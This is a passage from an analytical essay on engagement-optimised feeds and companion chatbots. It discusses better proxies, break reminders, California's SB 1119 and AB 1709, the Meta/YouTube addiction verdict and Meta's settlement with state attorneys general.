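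Children are a harder case for the optimist because they may have little to compare a product with. According to KSBY's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, Kaley, the plaintiff in the first case to reach a jury, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She testified that as a child she was on social media "all day long". Lawyers chose to bring her case, so it can't show how common such use is. YouTube's lawyers pointed out that she used YouTube less as she got older and averaged only about a minute a day on its short vertical videos.

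Switching may not help much either if people switch to something similar. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who are restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an interest in getting its rivals restricted too, but the claim is plausible, and it weakens the argument that competition will protect users.

### A better proxy or a smaller dose

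If the problem is a case of Goodhart's law, a company could look for a better proxy, replacing watch time with surveys, judgements made weeks later, long-term retention or reported wellbeing. This may not work against a superstimulus, because people may sincerely prefer the exaggerated version and say so in every survey. The alternative is to limit the cue or people's exposure to it, for example by having an AI companion express less emotion, interrupting long sessions, or banning appeals to stay when a user says goodbye.

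Kirk and colleagues' results show how these remedies can disagree. Suppose a developer has to choose between a warm chatbot and a cold one.

| Basis for the decision | Result in the trial | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging it is at first | Warm ahead by 11 points | Warm |
| How engaging it is after four weeks | Warm ahead by 4 points | Warm |
| Emotional health | No discernible difference | Either |
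| Limiting cues that increase wanting | Sadness at parting rose faster with warmth | Cold |

Waiting four weeks improves the measure but doesn't change the decision. Only the limit on cues favours the cold chatbot, and it isn't obvious that the limit is right. Users would lose something they liked, and the trial found no offsetting health benefit. Four weeks is short, and few of the participants were heavy users of companions. That is a reason to run a longer trial with heavier users, but not evidence that warmth harms them.

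Changing what is measured can also work where limiting a cue would not. In the earlier example of videos that keep playing after viewers fall asleep, there is no exaggerated cue to limit, but counting only the minutes when someone is awake would fix the problem.

### What a survey can measure

A more basic difficulty with surveys is that the kind of preference they measure depends on the question. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes this difficulty by dividing preferences into layers. At the same moment, a student might want to watch another video, have the goal of passing tomorrow's exam, think of herself as hard-working and value her friendships. Clicks mostly record her desire to watch another video, while a survey may record any of the others.

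The wording of a question can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. People's preferences also vary with whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A platform that asks "Was this worth your time?" might end up with a different feed from one that asks "What would you rather have done?", and neither answer is simply the user's true preference.

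Delaying the question creates another problem, because using a product can change what people want from it. People often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for six months may rate it highly because it has helped, or because the conversations have changed their standards.

Kanwal and Tran propose judging an AI system by how it changes people's preferences over time, including whether they would endorse the changes on reflection. This is a better target than satisfaction, but much harder to measure, because users can't report what they would have wanted if they had never opened the app. A randomized trial is more useful here than a survey of a company's own customers because its comparison group gives some idea of what those preferences would have been.

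The better proxies tested so far have helped, within limits. Chai retained more users when it trained on requests for a different reply than when it trained on conversation length, but a product that people feel unable to give up would also have high retention. The Twitter feed that Milli and colleagues re-sorted still showed attacks on the other political side, so a more accurate measure of people's wishes won't remove everything that critics dislike about feeds.

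### Whether breaks work

People who received Allcott and colleagues' tool for setting daily limits used social media less, which is the best evidence that limits on exposure work. These users chose their own limits, so the result is only weak evidence about limits that a court or a parent sets for teenagers.

A break reminder would have to stop users once their thoughtful side has had enough. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two-sided user, the user sees an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted posts after that point, where p is moreishness. That is 9 posts for a heavy user with p = 0.9 who still finds the app worth opening.

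Suppose the app now interrupts after every fifth post and the interruption always hands the decision to the thoughtful side. A user who has had enough one post after a reminder can see at most four more, and the expected number is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.1

A user who has had enough just as the reminder appears sees no unwanted posts. If that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere between two reminders, the average is about 1.6 unwanted posts instead of 9. If the user learns to dismiss half of the reminders on impulse, the average rises to about 3.8. If the user dismisses all of them this way, the reminders have no effect. The benefit therefore depends on whether a reminder still makes people stop and think after they have seen it a hundred times, which a trial lasting a few days wouldn't show.

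This argument for breaks doesn't depend on superstimuli. The same reminder would help someone scrolling through dull posts out of habit. If breaks work, that will support the idea that people have trouble stopping, but it won't show whether an exaggerated cue is the reason.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

Legislators and courts have started to apply some of these remedies, mostly to protect minors. Their rules can restrict the signal a system learns from or ranks by, the cues in its output, or people's exposure to it.

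The most detailed restrictions on cues are in California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, which requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from doing any of the following with a child:

- claiming to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion
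- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"

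The law also limits exposure. By default, a child can use a chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day and gets no push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit covers all of one company's companion chatbots together, but not those of other companies, so a child could spend six hours a day on chatbots from three companies.

The list reads like an attempt to regulate a superstimulus. It covers several features that De Freitas thinks strengthen attachment, including an apparent inner life and validation, and the time limits reduce constant availability. It doesn't restrict responsiveness or a non-judgemental manner, presumably because a chatbot would be of little use without them.

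Some of these cues are easier to police than others. An auditor can search a chat for claims to have feelings, but can't tell whether praise is disproportionate without deciding how much praise is normal. A teacher, a grandmother and a football coach would set that level differently. Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to say which natural signal a superstimulus outdoes.

The ban on discouraging breaks clearly covers a chatbot that pleads with a child to stay. It less clearly covers a chatbot that says it has "one more thing" to tell the child, the kind of reply that kept people longest in the farewell study. A company could argue that such a remark is just conversation. If a court agreed, the rule would ban the clingy replies that already make people want to quit but allow the most effective one.

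Another default turns off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory had no effect on how engaging people found the chatbot, so turning it off may do little to reduce the chatbot's appeal. For older teenagers, the text's reason for restricting memory is instead the risk that a chatbot's safety measures will degrade as it continues earlier conversations on dangerous topics.

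The law replaces lighter duties from the previous year. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that SB 243 required companies to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours. Under the new law, a company must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most duties start on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

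OpenAI supported the bill, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. A year earlier, the governor vetoed a stricter bill, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. It would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. Restricting particular cues and doses has proved easier to agree on than restricting the chatbots themselves.

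### California's rules for feeds

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1709, which bars social media platforms from giving users under 16 an "addictive feature". According to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*, the definition includes autoplay and any feed that uses information associated with a user or their device to recommend, select or prioritize what other users have posted.

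The law defines an addictive feed by the information it uses, whatever the feed is trying to maximize. Goodhart's law would suggest restricting the proxy being maximized instead. A feed that sorted posts by what each teenager had said they wanted to see, as Milli and colleagues' feed did, would count as addictive, but one that showed every teenager the same provocative posts might not, if it picked them without using information about any individual. The law therefore seems to rule out a better proxy as well as engagement.

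Google makes a related objection, arguing that personalized recommendations help young people find videos suited to their age, and CBS News quotes Meta making a similar argument about its own apps. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the definition is broad enough to amount to banning under-16s from social media. Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate lawsuits on 4 November 2026, claiming that the law violates free speech rights and the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. No court had ruled by 6 November, and the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it.

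### The trials over addictive design

The American trials have dealt with exposure more than cues, partly because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute, kept Kaley's lawyers from blaming Meta and YouTube for the posts she saw. They concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. KSBY reports that the jurors were instructed to disregard content.

In March 2026, the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports an award of $6 million, half of it punitive, with Meta responsible for 70%. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

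The verdict is weak support for the superstimulus account, although it is often described as a finding that social media is addictive. The jurors had to ignore the part of a feed where most exaggerated cues would be, such as angry posts or beautiful faces. They judged something much closer to moreishness. The case was also about only one person, and the companies blamed her troubles on other causes.

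A second trial in Los Angeles would have been the first for Snap, the maker of Snapchat. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *Snap settles with two teens during trial* that Snap settled shortly after jury selection began, and that the other companies had already settled. Lawyers for the plaintiffs expect the next test cases to start in March. Thousands of lawsuits are still pending, but any that settle will produce no findings about which features caused harm.

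### Meta's settlement and its rivals

In August 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories, and a judge approved the agreement the next day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and put the cost at about $18 billion over ten years, part of it conditional. The terms for users under 18 combine all three kinds of restriction.

| What the term restricts | Terms for teenagers |
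|---|---|
| Signal | They can choose a feed that isn't personalized |
| Cue | Meta hides the number of likes and blocks filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up |
| Exposure | Two hours a day by default, no access from midnight to 6 a.m., and a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use |

The ban on filters is the closest of these terms to a rule against a superstimulus in the original sense, since a filter can exaggerate a face the way an experimenter exaggerates a beak. The terms on exposure go further than the others, but *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a Stanford researcher who points out that they don't address infinite scroll. It also quotes a critic who thinks the agreement relies too much on parents. Parents can lift the daily limit, and the personalized feed stays on unless a parent or teenager changes the setting.

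Meta said the settlement's limits would only work if other companies adopted them too, which reverses Yudkowsky's argument about competing games companies. Under the agreement, the two-hour limit drops to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). About $5 billion of Meta's payment also depends on what its rivals do. By early November, neither YouTube nor TikTok had joined.

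The settlement could produce much better evidence about breaks and limits than anyone has now. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, and can report concerns to the states. However, a researcher quoted by Bansal and Hendrix expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. The public may then know that Meta shows a prompt every 15 minutes, but not how many teenagers put down their phones in response.
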